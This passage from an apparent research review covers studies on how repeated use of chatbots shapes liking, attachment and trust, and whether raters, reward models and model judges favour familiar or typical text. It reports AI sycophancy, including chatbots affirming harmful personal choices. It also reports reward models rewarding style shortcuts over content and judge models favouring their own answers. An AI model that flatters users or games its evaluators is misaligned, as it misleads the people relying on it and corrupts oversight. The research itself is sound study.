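The mere-exposure effect predicts the cold chatbot's gain. People used a plain, slightly off-putting chatbot without anything bad happening, and they found it more engaging as the weeks passed. They did not come to find it more helpful relative to the warm one, so a growing appreciation of its usefulness is not an obvious cause.

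If repeated contact were enough to increase liking, the warm chatbot's ratings should have risen too, because people talked to it just as often. Instead they fell, nearly cancelling the cold chatbot's rise, so average engagingness across the two groups hardly changed. People tiring of the warm style could explain the fall, but that kind of explanation could fit almost any pair of trends unless it specifies in advance when people will tire of each style.

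A simpler explanation is that people get used to a style, so warmth pleases them less and coldness bothers them less over time. Kirk and colleagues describe the decline in the warm version's appeal as habituation. Personal conversations also became less engaging relative to political ones. Their advantage was 2.6 points in the first session, but it fell by 0.22 points a session and was not reliable over the month as a whole. If this explanation is right, familiarity can weaken the appeal of an attractive style, and the ten-point advantage that a warm style might have with new users, as in the earlier example, could shrink with use.

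The trial can't show whether the cold version's gain came from familiarity with its style, because nobody switched chatbots at the end. After a month with the cold version, people might have liked any chatbot more, even one with a quite different style. To measure the familiarity effect F, the researchers would have needed to show everyone both styles after the four weeks. They also fitted straight lines to the ratings, so the slopes don't show whether most of the gain came in the first few days, as Zajonc's logarithmic curve would predict.

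The results also don't show whether people believed more wrong answers, because the researchers did not record whether the chatbot's claims in these conversations were accurate or how often people accepted false ones. They gave the five versions standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and most scores stayed within 2% to 5% of the ordinary model's. However, warmer models scored higher on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the trial used. The warm versions may therefore have deserved less trust when a user was mistaken, even though people rated them no less helpful.

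### Missing a chatbot while liking it less

Although the warm chatbot became less engaging, people became more attached to it. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and rose faster for warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, perhaps partly because people were about to lose access. Over the same month, people's ratings of how understood they felt by the chatbot fell by 1.70 points a week, also faster for warmer versions.

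Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction addiction researchers make between liking something and wanting it. By their classification, 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They would expect about one more person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more.

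At the end of the month, participants could leave or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% stayed. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session with one of the same five versions. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Warmth also increased people's interest in having an AI companion in future by 5.8 points after a month of conversations. A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. These results are consistent with repeated contact building attachment, but the researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so differences between the trials may have other causes.

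The study's measure of reliance combined whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. People using warm versions scored 2.7 points higher than those using cold ones. The topic of conversation mattered more than warmth. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. Both groups had the same number of conversations, so the amount of contact alone can't explain why the gap grew.

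### The same exposure with different results

A 28-day trial with ChatGPT found that subject matter had a similar influence. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, people said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

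| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All three groups used the same assistant daily for a month, but only two became more likely to choose it. This counts against the idea that exposure alone is enough to change people's choice. It fits an explanation based on experience, because people who discussed recipes or history learned little about how ChatGPT responds when someone describes a quarrel with a sister.

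The comparison has weaknesses. ChatGPT probably writes differently about a quarrel than about a recipe, so the groups may have had equal time with the assistant but unequal exposure to its more sympathetic style. The question also covered only personal issues, so it could not show whether people in the non-personal group became readier to accept ChatGPT's facts without becoming readier to confide in it. The groups also differed before the month began, by up to 11 percentage points. The researchers adjusted for this, but they had enrolled 2,539 people and excluded many for missed sessions or surveys, so the final groups may have differed in other ways.

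Among the people who could discuss anything, only 9.6% of conversations were about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, but preference for AI rose almost as much. One possible reason is that a few good conversations are enough to change someone's mind.

Two of Shi and colleagues' other experiments support this. They randomly assigned people to spend five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a chatbot or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Five minutes is too short to get to know an assistant's voice well, so the people who talked to the chatbot were probably reacting to how the conversation went. Another sign of this is that they rated AI as more supportive afterwards than they had expected, whichever partner they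 had originally wanted.

### Earlier research on companions

Older studies of companion chatbots also linked repeated contact to closeness, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots were much less capable. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) cite a 2022 study by Skjuve and colleagues, which followed users of the AI companion app Replika, as evidence that relationships with chatbots take about a week of regular contact to form. They also note that several studies lasting three to five weeks, including Croes and Antheunis's 2021 study of the chatbot Mitsuku, had no comparison group, so researchers can't tell whether the chatbot caused a change or it would have happened anyway.

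Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on people's social health or relationships. They did not test whether people believed what Replika told them, but their design would suit such a test because the word-game group would show how people's answers change over three weeks of a daily task without a chatbot.

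People may also carry their view of one chatbot over to another. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 users of companion apps to talk once a week to a generic chatbot that was new to them. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Perhaps familiarity with one AI helped them bond with the next, or some people may see human qualities in any chatbot once it stops feeling strange. The study covered perceptions such as how human-like the chatbot seemed, so it does not show whether trust in a familiar assistant's accuracy carries over to a new one.

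### Does readiness to take advice grow?

The clearest rise in trust-like ratings comes from a trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five consecutive days. To test whether personalised replies made a difference, the researchers gave one group a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations and a second group a chatbot that had a summary of their answers to a survey. A third group's chatbot had no information about them and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

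Ratings rose in all three groups. People's ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points a session, their feelings of closeness to it by 0.15, and their willingness to take its advice by 0.08. The analysis covered only people who completed all five sessions, so the increase was not caused by dissatisfied users dropping out.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute these gains to repeated exposure, which here includes everything that happened in the five conversations. Each day, people discussed a new topic and had another chance to judge whether the chatbot's suggestions were sensible. They could also try the advice on a friend or partner before the next session. Trust would rise in the same way if people had at first trusted the chatbot less than it deserved.

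People rated the chatbot's replies no more appropriate on the fifth day than on the first. If they had simply grown fond of it, or had gradually given higher ratings on every question, this rating should have risen too. The results therefore suggest a more specific change in how capable and useful the chatbot seemed, but they don't show whether familiarity or good advice caused it.

After the last session, participants also did a task that tested over-reliance directly. The chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Personalisation made no clear difference to how many impossible suggestions they accepted. Participants took this test only once, so it can't show whether five days of contact had made them more accepting. Giving the test to half of them on the first day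 would have answered that question.

A longer trial found no such growth. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three chatbots, while a comparison group had none. One chatbot affirmed whatever the user thought, another stayed neutral, and the third challenged the user's reasoning. All three ran on the same model with the same instructions about tone and layout, so they differed mainly in what they said about the user's views rather than in style.

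The researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice. But neither rating increased over the three weeks. Mood and certainty also stayed flat or fell slightly. If people were too ready to accept bad advice, that was true from early on and did not get measurably worse with further contact.

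Feeling understood was the only rating that increased from session to session. It rose for both the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, and faster for the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot kept any memory of earlier conversations, so the rise can't be explained by a chatbot gathering more information about the user over time. This makes it one of the better candidates for an effect of familiarity, although users might also have become better at explaining their problems and so received more fitting replies.

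Kirk and colleagues instead found that people felt less understood as the weeks went by. Participants in the two trials answered different questions at different intervals, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed public policy. These differences may explain the conflict, but neither trial shows that they do. Willingness to take advice rose over Akbulut and colleagues' five days but not over Ibrahim and colleagues' three weeks. A small gain in the first few days might be hard to detect in a trend over 12 sessions, or the difference may come from the chatbots themselves.

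People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. This difference appeared early and lasted, but didn't widen much as people got used to the chatbot. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three exchanges each, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Most of its appeal was therefore present from first use.

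### When researchers ask about trust itself

Most of these ratings concern liking or closeness, but a trial in the Netherlands measured trust more directly. For *Persuasion at First Sight?* (2024), Ischen, Araujo and colleagues invited people to chat with a virtual assistant on 15 weekdays. Each day it greeted them, asked what they felt like eating and recommended a recipe. On the fifth, tenth and fifteenth days, it also recommended a little-known brand of lemonade, and participants filled in a questionnaire. Eleven questions were about whether the assistant was competent, honest and acting in the participant's interest.

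| | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant (out of 7) | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| Liking for the lemonade brand (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.76 | 4.91 |

Among the 242 people who answered all three questionnaires, trust hardly changed with repeated use, even though the assistant stayed just as friendly and learned more about their tastes. The researchers didn't give a questionnaire on the first day, so they would have missed any rise in trust that happened in the first few conversations and then levelled off.

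Ischen and colleagues also tested whether people who used the assistant more in one week trusted it more in the next, and whether people who trusted it more went on to use it more. They found neither effect. But they paid participants a bonus for completing most of the conversations, and participants averaged 4.7 conversations out of a possible five a week. With so little variation in use, the analysis could hardly have detected either effect.

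People came to like the lemonade more, but their trust in the assistant did not increase. This resembles a mere-exposure effect on the brand, though the assistant also praised the drink each time. People who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 liked the brand more on day 15, but there was no such link between days 5 and 10. Trust also did not predict whether people later intended to buy the lemonade. The analysis left out ratings of two brands that the assistant had not recommended, so it can't rule out that people came to like lemonade in general more.

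Averages can also hide people whose trust moves in opposite directions. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) asked 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway to use My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. None had used it much before. They answered open questions after one week, halfway through and at the end.

Some participants found that talking to My AI became more natural. One of them, Julia, said after a month that "the threshold for talking to it is lower". Others became more critical as they noticed errors, advertising or a lack of openness about what happened to their data. Nobody reported a strong bond, and several said they would stop using it because they did not trust it. Many followed its suggestions on small matters, such as a carbonara recipe that one participant tried and liked, but were reluctant to rely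 on it for facts they couldn't verify.

As Julia's remark illustrates, a person may consult a familiar chatbot more readily without believing it any more, and questionnaires about trust could miss this. Someone who asks twice as many questions and checks the same share of the answers will accept about twice as many wrong ones. The study was small and recruited people through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

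Familiarity with a style can also lower trust. Ella, a language student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, was impressed by ChatGPT's fluency at first. Later she noticed that it "uses the same sentence structures over and over" and often said very little, and she came to see its style as a sign of shallow content. The bookkeeper could react in the same way if she found that her assistant answered every question with the same mild caution.

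### First impressions and longer use

Several shorter studies suggest that trust often rises early, but they don't show that it keeps rising. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people wrote with help from an AI system, and their trust in it rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each turn. The rise came mainly from people who began with little trust, while those who began with more stayed about the same. Some of the rise may be a statistical artefact, because people who give an unusually low first rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time. People may also have sensibly raised their ratings because the system was better than they had expected.

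*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured trust among students learning to program with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. After first using it, 49.3% trusted it more and 16.9% trusted it less. After extended use, 39.4% trusted it more and 36.6% trusted it less. Errors in code often become apparent, so longer use gave these students more reasons to raise or lower their trust.

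*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a single short conversation with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, and the rest had none. Those who talked to it feared it less, as Zajonc's safety explanation predicts after harmless contact. They also enjoyed it more, but took a more critical and realistic view of its abilities.

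### Do people trust an assistant because they use it?

Survey results seem simpler than the results of these trials. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports that among 934 people, those who trusted generative AI more also used it more often (standardised coefficient 0.31, adjusted for age, education and other characteristics). Bouyzourn and Birch also found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more. Both findings are what we would expect if use builds trust.

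But, as with Zajonc's roses, the cause could be reversed, and trust could lead people to use a chatbot more often. Suppose 50 of 100 students trust a chatbot before trying it and 50 are wary. Later, 40 of the trusting students and 20 of the wary ones use it often. Then 67% of frequent users are trusting, compared with 25% of the others, even though using the chatbot hasn't changed how any student feels about it.

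Some researchers assume the reverse, that trust leads to use. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) treats trust as a cause of using language models for emotional support. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a survey of software developers, treats trust as a cause of the intention to use generative AI and finds the two closely linked, with a coefficient of 0.49. But both papers measure trust and use, or intended use, at a single point in time, so their data would also fit the opposite assumption, that use leads to trust.

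The developers' survey also provides an indirect test of the link between fluency and trust. Trust was strongly related to the quality of a tool's output (0.60) but not measurably related to how easy the tool was to use (0.02). The test is only indirect because a tool can be awkward to use and still produce smooth prose. The developers also rated quality themselves, so some may have rated it highly because they already trusted the tool.

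Trust and use probably reinforce each other to some extent. A person who trusts an assistant a little tries it, gets a useful answer and returns. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to randomly assign how often people use an assistant, then measure their trust before and after. Kirk and colleagues' two trials came close by comparing one conversation with 20, but they recruited people separately for each trial and did not measure trust in the chatbot's accuracy.

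Frequency of use is also a poor measure of familiarity. Bouyzourn and Birch asked students how often they used ChatGPT and how familiar they were with language models. Students who reported high familiarity trusted ChatGPT no more than the rest, averaging 3.21 out of 5 compared with 3.25. When the researchers considered frequency, familiarity and understanding together, students who used ChatGPT often still trusted it more, and those who said they understood how language models work trusted it less. In the Chinese survey, by contrast, people who rated their knowledge of AI highly trusted it much more. Neither survey covered whether people could recognise a particular assistant's style, the kind of familiarity the bookkeeper has.

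## Do raters approve of text because it is familiar?

The people who rate answers for developers affect how an assistant writes to everyone. Raters read a lot of model-written text at work, and many presumably use assistants at home. If they favour answers that sound familiar, training on their ratings could make the assistant's style even more familiar.

### How ratings change an assistant

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting which of two competitors will win. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, set out the standard method. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

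P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance that a rater chooses it, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

The reward model then scores new answers in place of people, and the developer adjusts the assistant to maximise

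average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref).

π, the policy, is the probability that the assistant gives each possible answer. π_ref is the same probability for the model that training started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to that original model, which stops it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

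A simpler method is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Wang and colleagues tested this with 256 answers per question. Both methods give a rater's choice the same weight whether she made it because the answer sounded familiar or because it was accurate.

### A test of typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute typicality bias, the preference for conventional text, partly to the mere-exposure effect and processing fluency. They express it as

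r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

The reward for answer y to request x has three terms. The first, r_true, is the answer's real usefulness. The second, weighted by α, depends on how likely a base model would be to write that answer. A base model is trained only to continue text, not on ratings, so its probabilities are a rough guide to how typical the wording is. The weight α is zero if raters don't care about typicality and positive if they favour it. The third term, ε, is noise that depends only on the request, so it cancels when a rater compares two answers to the same request.

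Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, they checked whether the more typical answer was rated more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log-likelihood per token (a word or part of a word) under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

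Suppose two equally correct answers have average log-likelihoods of −1.5 and −2.0. Each token of the first is then about 1.65 times as probable, on average, as each token of the second. With α at 0.57, typicality gives the first answer a lead of 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.285, so a rater would choose it 1 / (1 + e^−0.285) = 57% of the time instead of 50%. A gap of 0.5 is ordinary, since the standard deviation among the HelpSteer pairs works out to about 0.6.

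The researchers also analysed all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

### From a slight preference to a narrow style

A preference this small can still change an assistant a great deal. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

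where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the quantity being maximised equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Zhang and colleagues substitute their formula for r. The typicality term becomes e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref^(α/β). The noise term is the same for every answer to a request, so Z(x) absorbs it. That leaves

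π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally useful answers, training therefore raises each answer's starting probability to the power γ and rescales the results. Suppose a base model would tell three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and α equals β, so that γ is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ were 5, the model would tell the first joke about 92% of the time. If raters had no typicality bias, γ would be 1 and the original percentages would not change.

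The change is large because the formula divides the reward by β. In the earlier example, typicality added only 0.285 to an answer's reward. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of producing that answer rather than the other by e^2.85, or about 17. The fitted α of 0.57 applies to the average log-likelihood per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so α doesn't give γ directly. The derivation therefore shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

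Assistants do show this kind of narrowing. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a joke about drinking, it kept producing versions of one pun about scientists and atoms. The jokes varied much more when they asked for several at once, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this way of asking made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model could evidently still produce varied answers, but the result doesn't show that raters caused the narrowing.

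In two families of open models, most of the increase in the predictability of their stories came before training on preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had OLMo-2 and Zephyr models write short stories at each stage of their training, and measured how surprising each story was under the other family's base model. After the stage in which models imitate example answers, stories were 9.2% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24.9% less for Zephyr. After the next stage, which used pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%. If typicality bias in preference data were the main cause, the second stage should have made the stories even more predictable.

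Preference training did make the stories easier for each family's own fully trained model to predict, relative to its base model, than the stories from the stage before. It may therefore have given these models a more distinctive voice without making their prose more conventional. The evidence comes from two small models, and the example answers could have come from assistants trained on ratings.

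### Does predictable text deserve its higher score?

Raters' preference for typical answers in HelpSteer would not be a bias if those answers were better. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers on correctness, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a rater judging helpfulness should prefer the clearer one. Clearer answers may also have more predictable wording.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce stories that were good but less predictable, and found it hard to separate predictability from quality. Raising the model's sampling temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often, produced a story in which a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries". They read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was meant to be less predictable, and judged the more predictable one better in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories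 had serious breaks in logic, compared with one of the eight more predictable stories. A rater who preferred the more predictable stories here would often have been right.

Length may also explain part of the HelpSteer result. The first few tokens of an answer are the hardest to predict, so a short answer can be less predictable on average than a long one in the same style. Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into this problem when the one-word story "Silence" came out as extremely surprising. They reduced it by showing the model the writing prompt first, and also adjusted for length when they analysed preferences. Zhang and colleagues' regressions include no term for length, so if raters like longer answers, some of that preference could appear as a preference for typical text.

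The correctness ratings are also flawed. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either assertively or cautiously and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. When the researchers carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves, they found that crowdworkers had missed more errors in the assertive ones. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong request, even though the request doesn't affect whether a statement is true. The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer seems to have affected how accurate they thought it was.

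If typical wording also makes an answer seem more correct, the HelpSteer test could understate the bias. Suppose a typical answer contains one more error than its rival but gets the same correctness rating because it reads more naturally. Matching the two answers on that rating hides the bias that raised it. The test could also overstate the bias, because the ratings may be too coarse to show that the more typical answer in a matched pair is slightly more accurate. The published figures can't show which problem is larger.

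Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four other datasets, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This shows the association is common, but most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so the researchers couldn't hold accuracy fixed. GPT-4 supplied all the preferences in one dataset, and another mixed different kinds of label.

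On balance, people probably do favour typical wording somewhat beyond what accuracy explains. How much of that preference is a mistake remains unclear.

### Typical language and a familiar assistant

Even a pure typicality bias would not show that raters favour an assistant they know. A base model assigns an answer the same likelihood whether the rater uses that assistant every day or has never used one. People with no experience of AI might still prefer conventional prose because they have spent their lives reading newspapers and letters.

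An assistant's voice can also differ from typical language, so a story can be typical of written English in general but not of a particular assistant. One way to measure the voice would be to subtract an answer's log-likelihood under the base model from its log-likelihood under the finished assistant. Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated this difference for their stories and expressed it as surprise per token. For OLMo-2, it was −0.57 for stories written after preference training, which means that they were easier for the finished model to predict than for the base model, and +0.43 for stories by the base model.

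Researchers could use this measure to run the ideal two-phase experiment with raters. They would assign people to use either assistant A or assistant B for a month, then ask both groups to rate new answers. If the A group rated answers with more of A's voice higher than the B group did, exposure would be the likely cause.

### Do raters' tastes change as they use AI more?

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether tastes shift with exposure. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how they wanted AI to behave and rated answers from 21 models. In 2025, the researchers recruited 530 of them again. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

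When these people saw their original descriptions, 92.0% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences. Nearly half made edits, mostly small ones. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% of descriptions to 49.8%.

This suggests that people's stated ideals are stable, but it is weak evidence about their taste in style. People may agree with their own earlier words just to be consistent. Someone can also keep asking for honest, concise answers while coming to prefer a particular layout without noticing.

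The choices people made in 2025 are better evidence. The researchers had trained one version of a Llama model on everyone's 2023 ratings and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. Participants then compared first replies from four models without knowing which was which. They chose the individually adapted version 31.8% of the time, the version trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the ordinary Llama model 22.0%, and one that had only a written description of the user 17.7%. Ratings from 2023 therefore still helped predict what people liked two years later, after most of them had started using AI much more.

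The lasting preference may have been little more than a preference for longer answers. The two trained versions wrote first replies that were 71 characters longer on average, and each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being chosen by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the individually adapted version kept a significant advantage, but the other trained version's advantage shrank considerably.

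The study also can't show whether exposure changed anyone's taste in smaller ways. Participants rated different answers in each of the two years, and nobody controlled how much AI they used in between. Repeating some of the 2023 comparisons would have tested this more directly.

People also gave higher ratings to flattery and agreement in these short conversations. With length and other traits held fixed, each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale went with a rating 2.25 points higher on a 100-point scale. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that ratings like these may overstate how much people will enjoy the same manner after weeks of use.

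### Reward models can exaggerate raters' tastes

A reward model may give more weight to style than the raters whose choices it was trained on. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. Raters chose the answer with a structured layout, such as a list, 65.5% of the time when the other answer lacked one. They chose the answer with a lot of jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had little.

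These raters may have had good reasons, since an answer with technical terms may come from a more knowledgeable source. The researchers therefore rewrote answers to have more structure, jargon, length, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as they could. People tended to prefer answers with less of these features, though the correlation was slight (−0.12 on average). A reward model's choices correlated positively with the features (0.36). It had apparently learned to use them as shortcuts, and it kept choosing answers with them when they no longer came with better content.

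If clear and accurate answers in the training data tend to be conventionally worded, a reward model may likewise learn to favour conventional wording even where it adds nothing. The assistant's style could then become narrower than raters wanted, even if no rater had a strong bias towards conventional wording.

More training can reduce reliance on such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Early in training, a reward model identified the preferred answer in 82% of pairs where people had voted for the longer one, but in only 57% of pairs where they had voted for the shorter one. With more data, it improved on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, without getting worse on those where they preferred the longer one. Larger models also relied less on length and layout.

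### Style control in public rankings

Public rankings of AI models face the same problem as reward models, because they too depend on people's choices between answers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the French government runs. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models side by side and votes for one before the website reveals the models' names. The website had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and it ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers say the ranking reflects what visitors prefer and does not measure how well a model performs a task.

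Hiding the assistants' names stops people from voting for a brand, but someone who uses one assistant all day may still recognise its layout, or find its answer easier to read without knowing why. The website needs no account and collects little information about its visitors, so its votes can't show whether people favour the assistant they already use. An optional question about which assistant visitors use most would allow a first look at this, though it couldn't separate the effect of familiarity from their original reasons for choosing that assistant.

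Chatbot Arena, a similar ranking with a worldwide audience, introduced a correction called style control, which treats each vote as depending partly on the models' underlying strength and partly on the style of their answers. It estimates how much voters are swayed by an answer's length and its numbers of lists, headers and bold phrases, then compares the models as if their answers had been alike in these features. Wang and colleagues used the same four features.

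Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a lead of 0.41 in log-odds. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that lead, 0.11 remains. A would win about 53% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

Wang and colleagues applied this correction while testing how well their reward models predicted three sets of preferences. It made little difference for choices by trained annotators who had followed detailed guidelines, but a much larger difference for votes from Chatbot Arena and choices by GPT-4. Detailed guidelines may therefore make ratings less dependent on length and layout, though the three sets also contained different questions and answers.

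Style control adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. Two answers of equal length and layout can still differ in tone and favourite phrases, which are much of what makes an assistant recognisable. The adjustment can also remove something useful, since a longer answer may contain information that a shorter one leaves out. It treats all voters alike, so it can't distinguish a layout that appeals to everyone at first sight from one that appeals to people who have grown used to it.

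### Do model judges favour text that is familiar to them?

Models now do much of the rating that people used to do. Familiarity is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because the probabilities a model assigns to a text show how predictable the text is to that model. Researchers usually report this as perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 10 means the text was about as hard for the model to predict as if each token had been drawn at random from ten equally likely ones.

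Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used perplexity to explain why models often favour their own answers. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the models' choices with people's votes. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

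Wataoka and colleagues could calculate perplexity for six of the eight models. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the model had written the answer itself. The researchers concluded that a model may favour its own answers simply because they are predictable to it. But they couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so they couldn't test the explanation on that model.

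Later evidence suggests that perplexity is not the whole explanation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as containing no commas or passing a code test. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

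They then compared only answers in the lowest quarter for perplexity. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should have been close to 1. It was 1.48 for computer code, but 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple instructions, where the result was compatible with no bias. The medical conversations had no known right answer, so the researchers used a majority vote among five models instead. A judge's own answers may also have had lower perplexity than the others within that quarter. The code result is good evidence that something besides perplexity can matter, while the other two results show little or no remaining self-preference.

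Recognition may be part of the reason. Pombal and colleagues asked each judge whether it had written a given answer. For computer code, the ratio was 1.88 when a judge correctly identified its own answer and 0.72 when it failed to. Studies of mere exposure in people, by contrast, usually find a smaller effect when people recognise what they have seen before.

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training strengthens a model's preference for predictable writing. Their models judged 200 pairs of stories at each stage of training, and the researchers estimated how much a story's predictability affected the choice, holding length fixed. By the best estimates, no trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about five points in the pairs that differed most. Training did make these models write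 more predictably, and it made their judgements more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which they saw the two stories.

The models judged only stories by the other family, so the experiment did not test whether they would favour their own family's style. The stories in each pair also came from models at different stages of training, which makes a preference for predictability hard to separate from a preference for stories by better-trained models. The wording of the question had a much clearer effect. All the models could tell a story from a scrambled copy of itself when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, the trained models could not do this reliably, and one Zephyr model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

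Model judges are also poor substitutes for individual people. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o received a description of each participant and read the same four conversations the participant had ranked. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings from the same session matched their favourite 68.8% of the time.

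## What happens when the familiar voice and the model behind it come apart?

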